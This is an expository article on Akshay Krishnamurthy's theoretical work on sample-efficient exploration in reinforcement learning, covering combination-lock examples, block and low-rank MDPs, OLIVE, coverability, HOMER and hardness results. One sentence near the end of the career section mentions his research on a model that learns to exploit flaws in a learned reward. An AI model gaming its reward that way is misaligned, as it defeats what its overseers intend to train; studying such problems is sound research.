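# Akshay Krishnamurthy's research on sample-efficient exploration in reinforcement learning

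## The exploration problem and Krishnamurthy's approach to it

Akshay Krishnamurthy is a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York City. Since about 2016, he and a changing group of co-authors have worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards by trial and error. They study the conditions under which an agent that receives rich observations, such as camera images or text, can provably learn to act well from a feasible number of trials. The answer depends largely on exploration, which means choosing actions to gather informative data, not only to earn immediate reward.

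### Episodes, policies and the cost of learning

Theorists in this area usually divide the agent's experience into episodes. In each one, the agent observes something, picks one of K actions, receives a reward and observes again. The episode ends after H rounds, where H is called the horizon, and the environment resets. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, and its value is the average total reward it earns per episode. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

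Sample complexity is the number of episodes an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016), Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford require that, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, the algorithm return a policy whose value is at least V* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where V* is the best achievable value. They want the number of episodes to grow only polynomially in H, K and 1/ε.

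A lock with 20 steps and two buttons shows why sample-efficient exploration is hard. Exactly one sequence of 20 presses opens the lock, the agent is rewarded only when it opens, and a single wrong press jams it for the rest of the episode. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so an agent that presses at random succeeds on average once in that many episodes.

If a light shows the agent whether the lock has jammed, the agent can work forward, replaying the presses it already knows are right and then testing each button at the next step. With two buttons and 20 steps, this takes 40 episodes. An agent that can tell the two conditions apart but doesn't know which one is the jam can test both buttons from both conditions at every step, which takes fewer than 80 episodes. If the lock is twice as long, the systematic agent needs 80 episodes, while random play succeeds about once in 1.1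 trillion. In general, for a lock with K buttons and H steps, systematic testing takes K × H episodes and random play takes about K^H on average.

### When no image comes back

The 40-episode agent depends on the light to recognise its current state, so that it can apply what it learned there in earlier episodes. Classical exploration algorithms also need to recognise states, because they keep a table of all states, count the visits to each and steer the agent toward those it has visited least. In the 2019 Microsoft Research blog post *Provably efficient reinforcement learning with rich observations*, Krishnamurthy explained that these methods fail with rich observations because the agent never sees the state directly and has to infer it.

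If a screen replaces the light on the lock, the agent sees a new photograph after each press, showing a cat while the lock still works and a dog once it has jammed. The photographs carry the same information as the light. But an agent that keeps a table gives each photograph its own row, and because no photograph repeats, every count stays at one. It presses left in one episode and right in the next, sees a new picture each time, and can't tell which press was the mistake. The only signal it can use is the reward at the end, so its chance of success is again one in 1,048,576.

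A bigger table doesn't help either, because the sample bounds for tabular methods grow with the number of distinct observations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this number is far too large when the observations come from a visual sensor. Even a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image can take 2^400 different values, which is more than 10^120.

The usual remedy is function approximation. The researcher fixes a class of candidate functions, such as all the settings of a neural network, and the agent searches that class for one that fits its data. This lets the agent generalize to observations it has not seen. In their tutorial slides *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy and Sun (2021) distinguish classes of policies, classes of value functions (which predict future reward for each observation and action) and classes of models of the environment's dynamics.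 The standard assumption in each case is realizability, which means that the class contains the true function, for instance the best policy or the correct value function.

In ordinary supervised learning, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so squaring the size of the class only doubles the requirement, and the number of possible images doesn't affect it. This does not carry over to reinforcement learning, because the agent's own policy determines which data it gets. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) stress this difference in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* and note that some problems require on the order of K^H episodes even when the function class is small.

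In the lock with photographs, learning to interpret the observations and learning to explore depend on each other. An agent that presses at random is still on the right path after 14 presses in only one episode out of 16,384. Nearly every picture it collects from the later steps is therefore a dog, and it has too few cats to learn to tell the two apart. To collect more cats, it would have to get far into the lock, which requires already being able to tell cats from dogs.

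The problem still looks solvable because the hidden situation is simple. Only two conditions per step underlie the endless supply of photographs, just as a robot's camera images may reflect little more than its location. Problems in which a few latent states generate the observations, and each observation can come from only one of those states, are called block MDPs. Much of Krishnamurthy's theoretical work identifies structural conditions like this one (others are Bellman rank, low-rank MDPs and coverability) under which exploration no longer requires exponentially many samples.

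### Three abilities

In a 2020 podcast interview with Microsoft Research, Krishnamurthy explained the difficulty more generally, crediting the account to a talk by John Langford, his colleague in New York. He said a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs three abilities: credit assignment, exploration, and generalization. Credit assignment is working out which decisions were responsible for an outcome. For example, an agent that reaches a pot of gold after a hundred choices must determine which of them mattered. Exploration is searching the environment thoroughly enough to find what the task requires, which blind wandering does not achieve. Generalization is applying what one has learned to situations that are never quite the same. Krishnamurthy illustrated this with an example from another colleague, Dipendra Misra, who had learned to cycle in Brooklyn and expected to be able to cycle in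 Amsterdam.

He said that existing work handled any two of these reasonably well, with mature algorithms and solid theory. Langford's slides on joint work with Misra, Mikael Henaff and Krishnamurthy, *Strategic Exploration via State Abstraction from Rich Observations*, match each pair with a family of methods and leave question marks where all three meet.

Tabular MDP methods explore and assign credit, but they don't generalize across observations, so they can open the lock with the light but not the one with the photographs. Contextual bandit methods explore and generalize, but they don't assign credit across a sequence of decisions. In a bandit problem the agent sees an observation, takes one action and collects its reward, as when a website picks a news story for a reader, so these methods are suited only to a lock with one step.

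The third family, policy improvement, was the common choice in practice. It includes policy gradient methods, which add a little noise to the current policy, check which small deviations raise the reward and adjust a neural network accordingly. This handles credit assignment and generalization, and Krishnamurthy said it works really well for continuous control. But it is a local search. On the 20-step lock, a policy with 19 correct presses earns the same reward as a policy with none, so small deviations give the agent nothing to learn from until it happens on the full sequence. The group's own version of the lock is harder, with 100 steps and ten actions. Misra (2020) puts the chance that random play reaches the main reward at one in 10^100 in *HOMER*, a blog post about the group's algorithm of that name. This version also pays a small bonus for taking a wrong turn, so an agent that follows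 the nearest reward learns to take that turn and misses the main reward.

In June 2020, Krishnamurthy said of combining the three abilities, "We certainly don't have robust algorithms for doing all three." Two months later, Langford (2020) wrote in the abstract of a seminar talk, *Latent State Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, that solutions for all three were "just now being discovered". The two statements are compatible, because the group had algorithms that provably combined the three abilities, but only for restricted classes of problems, and none was a robust general-purpose tool.

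Krishnamurthy was also careful about the word "provably". He claimed that his group could prove its algorithms had the three abilities, not that other people's algorithms lacked them. Misra thinks the proofs are useful in practice. Researchers can test an algorithm on perhaps one to twenty environments, and from those results they can infer little about the next one, whereas a guarantee covers every environment that meets its assumptions. If a proven algorithm keeps failing, at least one assumption must be false, so the developer knows where to look. This argument is fair, but it is weaker when nobody can check the assumptions in advance, which seems to be the normal case for images from the real world.

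The scheme of three abilities reappears as a heading in the reading list of Agarwal, Krishnamurthy and Langford (2020), in *FOCS 2020 tutorial on the Theoretical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, and in the abstract of Krishnamurthy's talk for Boston University's *CISE Seminar* (2022). The scheme is a good way to sort methods, but the evidence that the three abilities are hard to combine comes from the lower bounds of order K^H.

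### Career and collaborators

Krishnamurthy grew up in Silicon Valley and studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. According to his Microsoft Research biography, he then did a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under Aarti Singh, spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft in New York and two years as an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, and returned to Microsoft, where he is now a senior principal research manager. Judging by the courses listed on his website, he was at Massachusetts from fall 2016 to spring 2018.

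Krishnamurthy was interested in exploration before he worked on reinforcement learning. His papers with Singh from 2012 and 2013 dealt with adaptive sampling, for example to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. He uses the term "interactive learning" for any setting in which the algorithm uses feedback to decide what data to collect next. He said on the podcast that he moved to reinforcement learning because it is a very hard version of that problem.

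Almost none of this is the work of one person. The main stations, taken from the publication list that Krishnamurthy maintains, look like this:

| Year | Work | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | An algorithm for rich observations, limited to deterministic transitions | Alekh Agarwal, John Langford |
| 2016–17 | Bellman rank, a condition that covers many known problem types | Nan Jiang, Agarwal, Langford, Robert Schapire |
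| 2019 | PCID, an algorithm for block MDPs simple enough to implement | Simon Du, Jiang, Agarwal, Miroslav Dudík, Langford |
| 2020 | HOMER, a sturdier successor to PCID | Dipendra Misra, Mikael Henaff, Langford |
| 2020 | FLAMBE, an algorithm for low-rank MDPs, a broader class than block MDPs | Agarwal, Sham Kakade, Wen Sun |
| 2024 | Exploration based on coverability | Philip Amortila, Dylan Foster |
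| 2025 | Two papers on training language models from preferences | Foster, Audrey Huang, Tengyang Xie and others |
| 2026 | The "coverage principle", on how pre-training enables later training | Fan Chen, Huang, Foster and others |

Agarwal and Langford co-wrote most of the early papers. Foster, also at Microsoft Research, has since been Krishnamurthy's most frequent co-author, with more than twenty entries on the list. Du was a doctoral student on an internship when he became first author of the 2019 paper.

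As part of his turn to language models, Krishnamurthy also organized the 2025 workshop *Foundations of Post-training* with Foster, Huang, Adam Block, Nived Rajaraman and others. Post-training is the training that a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Two preprints from June 2026 deal with reasoning models. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) study how reinforcement learning improves a small model's mathematics. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask how a learner should design its own practice problems.

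### What he said in 2020 about benchmarks, dead ends and safety

Krishnamurthy gave the fullest public account of his views on this research in the 2020 podcast. He complained that the field's benchmarks reward the quality of the final policy and give too little weight to how much experience the agent needed to get there. In medicine or robotics, nobody can collect millions or billions of interactions first. He called the benchmarks "amazing" and credited them with pushing the field forward, but he thought they also shaped what researchers cared about, and he wanted test suites that prioritized data efficiency.

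Krishnamurthy also acknowledged that his own theory-first approach "just might not pan out" and that the group might hit a dead end after five or ten years of effort. One reason he gave is that any guarantee requires some modelling assumptions, and nobody knows which ones fit real applications. PCID and HOMER rely so heavily on a small set of discrete latent states that they do not really work in the real world, which lacks that structure. Theorists might be able to keep widening the assumptions until they cover most cases, or each type of application might need its own. He took some comfort in the many others in the field who were trying other routes. When people at his talks asked whether the work would pan out, he said he did not know but someone should try.

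The host also asked what could go wrong once such algorithms were deployed. Krishnamurthy said that bias, safety and fairness were real concerns, but that he did not claim to be an expert on any of them. He thought deployment was a long way off ("I don't encourage anyone to deploy Homer anywhere!") and said he would take advice from colleagues with that expertise if his work came close to it.

There is no sign of a later public statement by him on the risks of advanced AI. The abstract of a more recent talk, in the series *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute*, covers how language models can improve their own answers and how best to use computation when they respond. The published notes to an interview with Ramani and Chari, in *We condense 20 years of AI learning into 90 minutes*, describe his career and research. Some of his recent papers treat technical problems in alignment, such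 as a model that learns to exploit flaws in a learned reward, but a researcher could work on such problems while holding almost any opinion about how dangerous AI systems are.

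## Theorems on when exploration needs few samples

### Two lower bounds and a first way around them

The K^H lower bounds come from a version of the lock in which Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the working state and the jammed state at each of the H steps the same fixed observation, so the agent can't tell them apart. The only reward is a coin flip at the end, which comes up 1 with probability 1/2 + ε after the one secret sequence of actions and with probability 1/2 after any other. The agent in effect faces K^H slot machines, one of which pays slightly better, so it needs on the order of K^H/ε² episodes to find that machine with probability above two thirds.

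Two natural assumptions are not enough to make exploration sample-efficient in this construction. The first is that the agent need only consider memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. There are K^H of them here, and the logarithm is only H log K, so the class is small by the standards of supervised learning. The second is realizability, which means that one of the agent's candidate value functions is correct. If there are K^H candidates and they may depend on the whole history of actions, each can encode a different guess at the secret sequence, and the agent still has to try the guesses one by one.

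Together, the two assumptions are enough if the transitions are also deterministic. The correct value function must then be in the class and depend only on the current observation and action. This rules out the useless screen, where the same picture has a higher value in the working state than in the jammed one.

Under these three assumptions, the 2016 algorithm LSVEE (Least Squares Value Elimination by Exploration) searches the tree of action sequences depth first. At the end of each path, it checks whether all remaining candidate functions predict the same future value. It searches deeper only if they don't, and on the way back it discards the functions that fit the observed rewards and next-step values badly. Once it has done this at a latent state, the remaining functions predict the same value for that state, so later paths that lead there end quickly. With at most M latent states per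 step, the algorithm expands at most MH nodes of the tree.

The surviving functions can agree on a state's value even if some of their policies choose poor actions there. In a second phase, LSVEE therefore runs the survivors' policies and goes back to learn along the paths of any that fall short. In total it needs on the order of MH⁶K² log(N)/ε³ episodes, where N is the number of candidate functions. The method depends on returning to the same latent state by replaying a sequence of actions, which can't be done reliably if, say, a robot's wheels sometimes slip.

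### Bellman rank and OLIVE

Jiang and colleagues dropped the requirement of deterministic transitions later the same year. Their starting point is a consistency check on a candidate value function f. If f is correct, its prediction at one step equals, on average, the next reward plus its prediction one step later. The average Bellman error measures the gap:

E(f, π, h) = average of [ f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1}) ]

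Here x, a and r are the observation, action and reward at each step. Policy π chooses the actions before step h, and f's greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest predicted value, chooses the actions at steps h and h+1. If f predicts 0.9 at step 5, the agent earns 0.1 on average at that step, and f predicts 0.5 at step 6, the error is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3.

For each step h, these errors form a matrix with one row per candidate function and one column per data-collecting policy. The Bellman rank M is an upper bound on the rank of each of the H matrices. A million candidates give a matrix with 10^12 entries, but if its rank is M, then M numbers for each row and M for each column determine every entry.

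The rank is low when a few latent states drive the problem and the candidate functions look only at the current observation. The policy π then affects the error only through the latent state it leads to:

E(f, π, h) = Σ_s P(π reaches s at step h) × (average error of f starting from s)

This is an inner product of two vectors with one entry per latent state. For the lock with photographs the rank is at most 2, however many photographs there are.

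This is consistent with the lower bounds. On the useless screen, memoryless functions also give Bellman rank 2, but none predicts the right value in both latent states. History-dependent functions include the correct one, but their Bellman rank must be exponential in H, because otherwise the algorithm below would need fewer samples than the lower bound allows.

That algorithm is OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination). It first estimates what total reward each candidate function promises at the start of an episode, and then repeats four steps:

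1. Pick the surviving function with the highest promise and run its greedy policy.
2. Estimate that function's Bellman error at each step. If the errors sum to nearly zero, stop and return the policy.
3. Otherwise, choose a step h where the error is large. Collect new episodes with the same policy, but take a random action at step h.
4. Use these episodes to estimate the error of every surviving function at step h, and eliminate those whose error is large.

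A function's errors along its own policy add up to the difference between the value it predicted and the value the policy earned. When OLIVE stops, the chosen function's prediction is roughly correct for its policy. The correct function has zero error everywhere, so OLIVE never eliminates it. Because OLIVE chooses the remaining function with the highest predicted value, that prediction is at least as high as the best achievable value. Without this optimistic choice, the agent could spend exponentially many episodes on functions that are self-consistent but lead to poor policies.

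The low rank limits how long this can go on. If we ignore noise, each error at step h is the inner product of a policy vector p and a function vector q, both of length M. After an elimination with policy vector p₁, every surviving q is orthogonal to p₁. If OLIVE later picks step h again, the new function's q is orthogonal to p₁ but has a non-zero inner product with the new policy vector p₂. So p₂ can't be a multiple of p₁, and by the same reasoning each new policy vector is linearly independent of all the earlier ones. At most M vectors of length M can be linearly independent, so OLIVE picks each time step at most M times and stops after at most MH eliminations, which is 40 for the 20-step lock.

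With real data the errors are never exactly zero, and the proof replaces the counting of dimensions with an argument about shrinking volumes, at the cost of a logarithmic factor. Each elimination takes on the order of H²MK log(N)/ε² episodes. The factor K arises because a random action matches a given function's choice only once in K tries, and log N is enough because one batch of data tests all the functions at once. Multiplying by MH gives the bound:

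M²H³K log(N)/ε²

With M = 10, K = 4, ε = 0.1 and H = 100, OLIVE's bound is about 4 × 10^10 episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, and LSVEE's is about 10^17. Trying every action sequence once would take 4^100, or about 10^60, episodes. If H is 10 instead, OLIVE's bound is 4 × 10^7, but there are only about 10^6 sequences to try. OLIVE's bound is smaller than the number of sequences only when H is at least 14.

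These numbers describe growth rates, not how many episodes to plan for. The proof includes a constant of 4,608, which alone would raise 4 × 10^10 to about 2 × 10^14. The bound could in principle be improved, since the best lower bound that Jiang and colleagues could derive, for ordinary MDPs with few states, is on the order of MKH/ε², or 4 × 10^5 here. OLIVE also enumerates all N functions, so it is impractical to run even though it establishes a bound on samples.

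### Block MDPs and low-rank MDPs

In a block MDP, the next latent state depends on the current one and the action, and the transition may be random. Each observation can come from only one latent state, so some decoder maps every observation to its latent state, but the agent doesn't know the decoder.

A low-rank MDP puts the structure into the transition probabilities themselves. The probability of moving from observation x to x' under action a is an inner product of two unknown d-dimensional feature vectors:

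T(x' | x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), μ(x')⟩

Every block MDP has this form. Let φ(x, a) list the probability of each next latent state, and let μ(x') list the probability that each latent state generates x'. The dimension d is then at most the number of latent states.

Low rank doesn't guarantee a small number of latent states. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved in *FLAMBE* that for any d of at least 2 and any number n, some environment with n observations has rank d but needs n latent states as a block MDP. For an example with d = 2, suppose each observation is a photograph drawn from one of two albums, which contain the same photographs in different proportions. The current photograph determines the probability that the next one comes from the first album, and this probability is different for every photograph. Two features describe all the transitions, but no two photographs have the same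 transition probabilities, so a block model can't group any of them.

Letting latent states share observations only partly closes the gap. Agarwal and colleagues also constructed problems of rank about n² that need a number of latent states exponential in n, because feature vectors, unlike probabilities, can have negative entries.

The extra generality costs OLIVE nothing in samples. The chance that a policy reaches a given observation is the inner product of its average φ at the previous step with μ, so the Bellman rank is at most d. The agent still needs a class of candidate features that contains the true φ, since low rank alone doesn't remove the dependence on the number of observations. (The FLAMBE algorithm was an attempt to make learning in low-rank MDPs computationally feasible as well.)

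### Coverability

Coverability depends only on the environment and the policies under consideration, whereas Bellman rank depends on the environment and the candidate functions. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), who did not include Krishnamurthy, introduced coverability in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can succeed only if the data cover the situations that matter.

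Let d_h^π(x, a) be the probability that policy π sees observation x and takes action a at step h, and let μ_h be any distribution over such pairs. Then

C_cov = min over μ_1, …, μ_H of max over π, h, x and a of d_h^π(x, a) / μ_h(x, a)

In words, someone who knows the environment designs the best possible dataset, and C_cov is the largest factor by which any policy visits any pair more often than that dataset does. (Strictly, the minimum and maximum are an infimum and a supremum.)

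For a block MDP, μ_h can be built by picking a latent state uniformly, drawing an observation from it, and picking an action uniformly. If s is the latent state behind x and q(x | s) is the probability that s generates x, then μ_h(x, a) = q(x | s) / (number of latent states × K). A policy must be in s to observe x, so it observes x with probability at most q(x | s). The ratio of its probability of reaching (x, a) to μ_h(x, a) is therefore at most the number of latent states × K, however many images there are. For the lock with photographs, this bound is 2 × 2 = 4.

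The agent can explore with few samples if the ideal dataset exists, even though it doesn't know what that dataset is. Xie and colleagues showed that C_cov equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair, taken at the step where this sum is largest. If the sum is small, the policies overlap heavily, so new ones can't keep taking the agent to pairs it has rarely seen. GOLF, an existing algorithm that also follows the most optimistic surviving function, then needs on the order of H²C_cov log(N)/ε² episodes, ignoring other logarithmic factors. With 10 latent states and the earlier numbers, C_cov is at most 40 and the bound is about 4 × 10^7, a thousandth of OLIVE's.

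The result also assumes Bellman completeness. For every function f in the class, the class must also contain f's backup, the function that gives the expected reward plus f's best prediction one step later. This assumption is stronger than realizability. Adding functions to a class can only help realizability, but it can break completeness because the class may not contain the new functions' backups. Even for block MDPs with irrelevant noise, Xie and colleagues did not know how to build a complete class from a set of candidate decoders. They left open whether coverability and realizability suffice without completeness.

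Coverability also gives useful bounds in some problems where Bellman rank does not. For example, a robot's camera images may include a television whose programme changes over time regardless of what the robot does. C_cov is still at most K times the number of states that the robot can influence. Xie and colleagues constructed a two-step problem of this type, with two actions and d background states, in which C_cov is constant but OLIVE needs on the order of d episodes. OLIVE averages Bellman errors, so positive and negative errors can cancel across background states. GOLF squares the errors before averaging them, and the number of episodes it needs grows only logarithmically with d.

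GOLF never constructs a dataset with good coverage. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024) made that the goal in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*. They look for a mixture p of policies that keeps the following quantity small for every policy π:

average under π of [ d^π(x, a) / ( d^p(x, a) + ε d^π(x, a) ) ]

This measures average coverage rather than coverage of the worst pair, and the ε term (a tolerance here, not the error of the final policy) limits the weight of pairs that the mixture rarely reaches. The authors proved that the best achievable value never exceeds C_cov, even though the mixture must consist of real policies and C_cov allows an arbitrary ideal dataset.

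If the dynamics are known, the agent can build the mixture one policy at a time. Each new policy maximizes an ordinary reward that is high where the earlier policies rarely go, so any standard reward-maximizing method can find it. For block MDPs, "rarely" is measured relative to the dataset from the two-line argument above. Low-rank MDPs have a similar explicit reference distribution, and their C_cov is at most d × K.

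When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm CODEX estimates a model, computes a covering mixture for that model, collects data with it and repeats. The result is useful for any reward specified later. CODEX needs a class of models that contains the true one, and on the order of H⁸C_cov³/ε⁴ episodes, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At H = 100 the factor H⁸ alone is 10^16, so its sample guarantee is much weaker than GOLF's. Amortila and colleagues also accept that coverability is generally a narrower condition than those based on Bellman errors, but their approach breaks exploration into steps practitioners already know how to carry out.

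### When a simple hidden problem stays hard

A problem that takes few samples when the agent sees the latent states can take many more when it sees only observations such as images. Amortila, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, ruling out a generalization suggested by block MDPs, that the number of extra samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders. For any N of at least 4, they constructed a problem with N candidate decoders, two actions and only about log N steps, in which the agent knows the latent dynamics completely in advance. The agent would need no episodes if it saw the latent states, but it needs on the order of N/log N episodes when it sees only the observations.

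The latent states form N binary trees with N leaves each. An episode starts at the root of a random tree, and the agent earns a reward only if it reaches the leaf whose number matches the tree. The agent observes the tree's number shifted by an unknown amount. Knowing the shift would solve the problem, but a wrong guess reveals almost nothing, so the agent has to try nearly every possible shift. With N = 2^20 decoders (about a million), log₂ N is 20, while N/log₂ N is more than 50,000.

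The number of latent states in this example is about N², which is why it doesn't contradict the results for block MDPs with few latent states. The authors worked through many standard conditions to see which survive the move behind rich observations. Some of their verdicts are:

| Property of the problem with visible states | Still learnable behind rich observations? |
|---|---|
| Few states | Yes |
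| Low-rank transitions | Yes |
| Known, deterministic dynamics | Yes |
| Known, random dynamics | Not in general |
| Low Bellman rank | Not in general |
| Low coverability over all policies, with a class of candidate models | Open |

The negative result for Bellman rank does not contradict OLIVE's theorem, which requires low rank for functions of the observations themselves. Amortila and colleagues explain the pattern by what each condition restricts. Structure in the value functions is useful only once the agent has a good decoder and helps too little in learning one, while structure in the transitions sometimes does help the agent learn a decoder. Their main positive result concerns pushforward coverability, which requires a single distribution to cover the outcomes of every individual transition, not just the states that whole policies reach. Under this stronger condition, the number of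 samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of decoders.

All these guarantees assume that the agent has candidate value functions, models or decoders. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) asked what an agent can do with only a class of policies. They constructed problems with two actions, 2^H policies and a coverability (over states only) of 2. Even with a simulator that returns the reward and next observation for any observation and action the agent chooses, any deterministic algorithm that picks a policy from the class needs a number of samples exponential in H to come within 1/8 of the optimum.

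Their problems are again locks with photographs, with about 2^H pictures of cats for the working state and 2^(2H) pictures of dogs for the jammed one. For 20 steps, that makes about a million cats and a trillion dogs. An agent that feeds the simulator arbitrary pictures will almost always pick a dog, so the simulator doesn't help it reach the later steps. By contrast, earlier work had shown that low coverability and a realizable class of value functions suffice if the agent can return to observations it has already seen. The two results are consistent because the value functions matching these policies are so numerous that the logarithm of their number is exponential in H.

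An agent that can start episodes from a distribution with good coverage doesn't have to find the later steps by itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that it can still need exponentially many samples if the best policy may lie outside the policy class. Their proof adds decoy states that the starting distribution includes but the agent can never reach from the normal start. The decoys reverse the final reward, so any fixed sequence of actions from a later step earns the same average reward as a fair coin flip. It remained open whether such starts would suffice for a class that contains the optimal policy.

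Neither construction applies to block MDPs if the agent can start from a covering distribution and also return to any observation it has seen. By returning to the same observation repeatedly, the agent can try different actions there and find out which latent state it is in, beginning at the last step and working backward. The algorithm uses this to build a small tabular MDP that predicts the value of every policy in the class to within ε. It needs no candidate decoders, and the number of samples is polynomial in the number of latent states and actions, the horizon, 1/ε and the logarithm of the number of policies. The starting distribution must satisfy the stronger, pushforward form of coverage. Returning to an exact observation is realistic in a simulator or a game but rarely on a physical robot.

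## Computational cost and tests in simulated environments

### Why few samples can still mean endless computation

OLIVE's bound of about 4 × 10^10 episodes for the running example (10 latent states, 4 actions, 100 steps, ε = 0.1) does not count the computation needed to check every candidate function against each new batch of data. If the candidates are the settings of a tiny neural network with 1,000 weights, each of which can take two values, there are 2^1000 of them, or about 10^301. The sample bound includes only the logarithm of that number, about 693, so the algorithm needs a moderate amount of data but would take far too long to run.

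Fitting a neural network to labelled data can also take exponential time in the worst case, yet it usually works in practice. Theorists therefore often take supervised learning for granted and study what else an agent needs. They assume access to an oracle, a subroutine that solves one kind of optimization problem, and call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it gets by with polynomially many basic operations and oracle calls. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, a paper that Krishnamurthy co-wrote, allowed three oracles:

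- Cost-sensitive classification takes observations with a cost for each action and returns the policy with the lowest average cost.
- Linear programming returns the value function that maximizes a linear objective under linear constraints.
- Least-squares regression returns the value function closest to a set of target values.

They proved that OLIVE can't be implemented efficiently with these oracles unless P = NP. In each round, OLIVE must find the value function and policy that together predict the highest return while satisfying every Bellman-error constraint from earlier rounds. This search is NP-hard even in a small tabular MDP, where all three oracles run in polynomial time, so an implementation that needed only polynomially many oracle calls would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

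The theorem concerns OLIVE's way of searching and doesn't show that exploration itself is intractable, since older algorithms handle tabular MDPs efficiently. For rich observations with deterministic latent transitions, Dann and colleagues developed an oracle-efficient algorithm, VALOR. It searches like its predecessor LSVEE but stores a separate value estimate for each latent state it visits. To check whether the remaining functions agree at a new node, it uses linear programming to find the highest and lowest values they allow there.

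VALOR's sample bound is on the order of M³H⁸K/ε⁵, where M is the number of latent states per step. In the running example, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ episodes, compared with 10¹⁷ for LSVEE, though a version of VALOR with different oracles has a better bound than LSVEE. Like LSVEE, VALOR isn't suited to random transitions.

### From PCID to HOMER

The 2019 algorithm PCID (Policy Cover by Inductive Decoding) was the group's first oracle-efficient method that allowed some randomness in the transitions. It works forward through the episode, and at each step it trains a classifier to predict the previous latent state and action from the current observation. Observations from the same latent state lead to the same predictions, so PCID can group them. It then builds a model of the transitions between groups and plans a route to each one.

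In the interview with Microsoft Research (2020), Krishnamurthy described two weaknesses of this design. The agent never sees the previous latent state, so PCID has to use its own earlier prediction as the training label, and a wrong prediction spoils the labels at every later step. Planning also fails when the learned model is wrong.

HOMER avoids both problems. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that repeats the following steps for each time step h:

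1. Collect transitions. The agent picks one of the policies it has already learned for reaching step h − 1, follows it, and then takes a random action. Each transition consists of an observation, an action and the next observation.
2. Splice. Flip a coin for each pair of transitions. On heads, keep the first one as it is. On tails, replace its final observation with the final observation of the second.
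3. Train a classifier to tell real transitions from spliced ones. The classifier must compress each observation into one of N codes before it makes its prediction.
4. Treat all observations at step h with the same code as one abstract state.
5. For each abstract state, give the agent an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it, and learn a policy that maximizes this reward. These policies form the policy cover for step h.

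After the last step, HOMER uses the policy covers to collect data from everywhere in the environment and learns a policy for the real reward.

The lock with photographs shows why the classifier finds the latent states. Suppose the agent already has one policy that reaches the working state and one that reaches the jammed state. If it uses them equally often and then presses a random button, a quarter of the next pictures are cats and three quarters are dogs. The best possible classifier gives the following probability that a transition is real:

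T(x' | x, a) / ( T(x' | x, a) + ρ(x') )

Here T is the true transition probability and ρ is the overall frequency of x' in the data. Pressing the right button in the working state always leads to a cat, so the answer is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 for any cat picture and 0 for any dog picture. The frequency of the individual photograph cancels out of the fraction, so all pictures of the same animal get the same answers, and two codes are enough to store everything the classifier needs.

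Misra and colleagues call two observations kinematically inseparable if the dynamics leading into and out of them are the same. Exploration depends on the dynamics leading in. Because inseparable observations share these, a policy that is best at reaching one is also best at reaching the other, so the agent needs only one policy for each group of inseparable observations.

HOMER dropped PCID's requirements of a fixed starting state and a margin γ, the minimum amount by which the histories leading to any two latent states must differ. It still assumes that, for each latent state, some policy reaches it with probability at least η. It guarantees that, for every latent state, the cover contains a policy that reaches the state at least half as often as the best policy does.

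For step 5, HOMER uses an older method called policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), which learns the last action first and then works backward. Its proof assumes policy completeness, meaning that the policy class contains a best action rule for each step, whatever policies the agent follows afterwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues later proved that PSDP can fail without this assumption, so a better analysis of PSDP couldn't remove it.

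### Which supervised problems are enough

HOMER's classifier compares two observations, one from before an action and one from after it. Ordinary regression is simpler because it predicts a label from a single observation. Earlier work had shown that exploration in block MDPs is at least as hard as ordinary regression. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) proved in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that, under cryptographic assumptions, it can be harder, so a fast method for ordinary regression would not necessarily make exploration fast.

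Their proof uses a puzzle called learning parities with noise, in which the solver must recover a secret string of bits from clues. Each clue gives a random set of positions and whether the string has an odd or even number of ones there, but many of the clues are false. Cryptographers believe that recovering the string becomes extremely slow as the share of true clues approaches one half.

In a simplified version of the construction, there are two latent states and two time steps, and each observation contains a clue that starts out true, say, 51% of the time. The environment flips the clue if the latent state is 1. An encrypted copy of the latent state makes the observation decodable in principle. In supervised learning, accurate labels identify the latent state, so the learner can undo the flip and recover clues that are 51% reliable. An exploring agent has no labels and can only compare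 the two observations in an episode. The comparison cancels the effect of the latent state but combines the errors, so the resulting clue is only 50.02% reliable.

The full theorem covers longer episodes. For any polynomial factor, there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than regression by at least that factor. Golowich and colleagues also proved a stronger result about oracles, under a different cryptographic assumption. In some block MDPs, even an agent with a regression oracle needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate answers from the oracle. In these MDPs, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over latent states, so the agent cannot efficiently generate labels that contain information about those states.

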